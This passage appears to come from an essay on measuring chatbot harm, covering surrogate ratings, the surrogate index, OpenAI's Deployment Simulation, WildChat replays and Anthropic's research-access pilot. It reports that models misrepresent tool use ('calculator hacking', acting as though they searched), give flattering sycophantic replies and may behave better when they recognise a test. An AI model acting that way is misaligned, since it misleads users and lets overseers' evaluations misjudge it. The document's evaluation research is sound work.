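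*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) gives a small example of how a higher average can hide lower scores for some users. The study used logs from a health chatbot to estimate what would happen if the chatbot always used tools such as web search. The estimated overall score rose, but it fell for people who knew little about health and were confident in their own abilities. The pilot had only seven users, so it can't show how common this problem is.

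Researchers can't ethically assign people in crisis to a chatbot they expect to do harm. They could instead compare the product such people already use with a more cautious version, while clinicians watch for signs of harm and stop the trial if necessary. That would show whether the more cautious version helps, but not how much harm a chatbot worse than the current product would do.

### Checking ratings on a few versions

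Researchers can also collect cheap ratings for many versions of a chatbot but follow users over time for only a few. They estimate how ratings relate to later outcomes in those few versions, then use that estimate to predict outcomes for the rest.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested a similar method on replies to 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. A cheap AI judge scored replies from five versions of a chatbot, and GPT-5, which cost 16 times as much, scored a small share of them. The researchers used the replies with both scores to convert the cheap scores into estimates of GPT-5's. With GPT-5 scoring 5 percent of the replies, the method ranked 99 percent of pairs of versions correctly, at about a fourteenth of the cost.

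They also checked whether the conversion still worked for each version. It overestimated the quality of one version, which they had deliberately made unhelpful. Without that check, they would have reported a misleading score.

The study used easily collected scores to predict another model's opinion, which takes seconds to get. Checking a new chatbot against real harm would mean following some of its users for weeks or months. Converting the scores into predictions also assumes that a higher score never goes with a worse outcome. That assumption fails if the replies people like best are flattering and harmful.

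Suppose a company has ratings for 20 versions of its chatbot. For four of them, it also finds out how many users made up after a quarrel. The table uses invented numbers to compare each version with the current product.

| Version | Effect on rating (points out of 7) | Effect on share who make up (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| B | +0.2 | −1.5 |
| C | +0.4 | −2.0 |
| D | +0.5 | −4.0 |

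The best-fitting line is

effect on making up = 0.25 − 7.5 × effect on rating

The line fits the four versions well, with an R² of 0.87. For a fifth version that raises ratings by 0.3 points, it predicts a fall of 2 percentage points in the share who make up. But because the line is based on only four versions, the 95 percent range for that prediction runs from a fall of 5.2 points to a rise of 1.2, so the company wouldn't know whether the fifth version was harmful.

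A few points can easily lie near a line by chance. The next table shows how often R² would be at least 0.5 if ratings were unrelated to the outcome. It assumes the effects follow a bell curve.

| Versions followed | Chance of an R² of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 29% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 20 | 0.05% |

Measuring an effect to within 1 percentage point also takes roughly 19,000 users per version, if about 55 percent of people normally reconcile. Twenty versions plus the current product would need about 400,000 users, which only a large company could manage.

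Sigerson and colleagues also warn that one version may, by chance, get users who are slightly more cheerful, and who both give higher ratings and reconcile more often. Across many experiments, these chance differences can make the measured effects on ratings and outcomes correlate even if the versions are identical. Researchers can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's users in two, then measuring the effect on ratings in one half and the effect on outcomes in the other.

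A few long experiments can still show that a rating predicts badly, even when they are too few to produce a reliable formula. But companies tend to stop tests that are obviously going badly, so the experiments that run long enough may include few of the most harmful versions.

### The surrogate index

Researchers don't have to rely on a single rating. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction of a later outcome:

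1. In a panel, researchers record the early measures and the later outcome, and work out a formula that predicts the outcome from the measures.
2. In a randomized experiment, they record only the early measures, and use the formula to predict each person's outcome.
3. They compare the average prediction in the two groups.

Suppose a panel finds that each extra point of willingness to apologise goes with 4 more people in 100 making up, and each extra point of feeling in the right goes with 3 fewer. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, flattery lowered willingness to make amends by about 0.5 points and raised feeling right by about 1 point. The predicted effect would be 4 × (−0.5) + (−3) × 1, or 5 fewer people in 100 making up. (Only the panel's numbers are invented.)

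Several measures can predict an outcome better than one, because a change may improve a single measure without improving the outcome. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertising. If people who click on informative adverts often buy the product, clicks will seem to predict sales, but clickbait attracts clicks from people who have no interest in buying. Also measuring the time people spend on the seller's website would probably reduce the error.

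Researchers tested the method on a job-training programme at four sites in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from the other three. Measures from the first year and a half were enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years closely.

The method depends on three assumptions. The experiment must compare similar groups, which random assignment provides. The early measures must together reflect the treatment's entire effect on the outcome, a condition known as Prentice's criterion. The same early answers must also predict the same outcomes in the panel and in the experiment. Athey and colleagues show that researchers can't test these assumptions using only the panel and the experiment's early measures.

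The last two assumptions are doubtful for chatbots. A false belief or a missed phone call may not affect any answers in the early survey. People also usually keep using the chatbot after that survey, so it can go on affecting them in ways the survey couldn't have recorded.

The biggest problem is that models change between the panel and the experiment. People might feel understood by one model because it helped them think through a quarrel, and equally understood by the next because it agreed with everything they said. Their answers would be the same, but fewer of them might make up with the other person after using the newer model. The California test was easier because all four sites belonged to the same programme. If a company also trained its next model to score well on the index, the formula could go out of date faster.

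Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indexes that have successfully predicted long-term results. For chatbots, each entry would need a date and a description of the models it covered, and researchers would have to keep checking it against new outcomes.

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes Deployment Simulation, a method OpenAI uses to make its tests more like ordinary use. Researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. An unreleased model writes the next reply, and another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as encouraging emotional reliance or lying about the use of tools. After the release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations to see whether the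 forecast was right.

They tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did it predict whether banned content would become more or less common? | Yes in 12 of 13 cases where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, compared with 7 of 13 for tests using prompts that had caused trouble before |
| How far off was the predicted rate? | Typically by a factor of 1.5 |
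| What was the worst error for GPT-5.4? | It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 |
| Did it beat simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model? | It was closer for 11 of 20 behaviours, but no better on average |

The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do sums while acting as though it had searched for something. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation didn't fully reproduce the real product, a problem OpenAI may be able to fix. The old rates were hard to beat as predictions partly because many behaviours' rates had barely changed. The simulation was closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold.

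Models also seem less likely to identify these simulated conversations as tests. When asked to pick out tests, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations and 5.4 percent of the real ones as tests, compared with nearly all of the standard tests. This matters if models behave better in conversations they identify as tests.

Deployment Simulation predicts what a model will write, but not whether people will be harmed. Its checks can show how often a model encourages emotional reliance, but not whether anyone became dependent on it. Each simulation also stops after one reply, so the user never responds. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

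The simulation could still help forecast harm. If long trials showed how much a certain kind of reply harms people, the simulation could help estimate how many people would receive such replies from a new model.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by giving people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 of these conversations. The rates of misbehaviour in the new replies had a correlation of 0.65 with the rates in real use. When they ranked the models on each behaviour, the average correlation between the WildChat ranking and the real-use ranking was 0.57.

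Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly identified the better of two models 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. WildChat is therefore useful for a rough outside check, but not for choosing between two similar models.

WildChat did much worse on behaviours involving longer tasks and tools. About two thirds of the conversations Sheahan and Carroll sampled had at most two user messages, and the whole sample dates from 2023 or 2024. People who know that strangers will read their chats may also leave out their most private troubles, which often matter most for harm.

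### Access to logs and outcomes

In 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR study how people use Claude. Each team wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. Claude answered the questions for every conversation, and the researchers received only the totals and descriptions of groups of similar conversations. They were free to publish results that Anthropic didn't like.

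The pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time. The teams couldn't read the Claude conversations, so they tried out their questions on WildChat first. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude conversations because people use the two differently.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against using Claude's descriptions of conversations to estimate how common a harm is. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, and it may describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". Researchers can reduce this error by allowing the answer "nothing notable".

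Privacy protection can also make rare harms harder to study. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. The data are hard to trace partly because Anthropic removes any group of conversations that is too small, and it plans to raise the minimum size substantially. This helps protect privacy but may also remove the rarest and most serious cases. Each team's data also came from a separate sample of conversations, so the pilot couldn't show how anyone was doing months later.

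People can instead donate their own transcripts, as the 52 participants in the study of oracle use did. Researchers can then ask the donors about their lives, but the chats often contain other people's secrets.

Researchers could also link chats to health records, as Morrin and colleagues propose. This would work best if users gave consent and a company then randomly assigned each of them a version of its chatbot. Researchers would later compare hospital admissions between the versions. People who stopped answering surveys would still be in the data. But if serious harm affected 1 user in 10,000, even 100,000 volunteers would include only about ten cases. A leak of private chats linked to medical histories would also do a great deal of damage.

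None of this removes the delay, but companies can keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old version after a release. Facebook ran an experiment on notifications for more than a year, which shows that long tests are possible, though maintaining an old version costs money. Mitchell and colleagues add that volunteers for such studies may not be typical users.

### A checklist for reading a rating study

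Medical researchers have a reporting checklist for trials that rely on surrogates, called *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*. The companion guideline for planning such trials, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, tells researchers to validate a surrogate before they use it. Readers can ask similar questions about a study of chatbot ratings:

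- **Raters:** Were they judging a conversation about their own problem or a stranger's?
- **Comparison:** Did the researchers compare the chatbot with another chatbot, a person or nothing?
- **Outcome:** Did they measure what people later did, knew or could do?
- **Follow-up:** How long did they wait, and how many people had dropped out by then?
- **Claim:** Is the conclusion about the direction of an effect, its size, a ranking, how common a harm is or who suffers it?
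- **Link to harm:** How many separate experiments connect this rating with the later outcome? An R² from three or four means very little.
- **Rare harm:** If the study found no cases among n people, could the true rate still be as high as 3/n?
- **Training:** Did the developers train the chatbot to score well on this rating or a similar one?
- **Date:** Do people still use the model, and has anyone repeated the check on a newer one?
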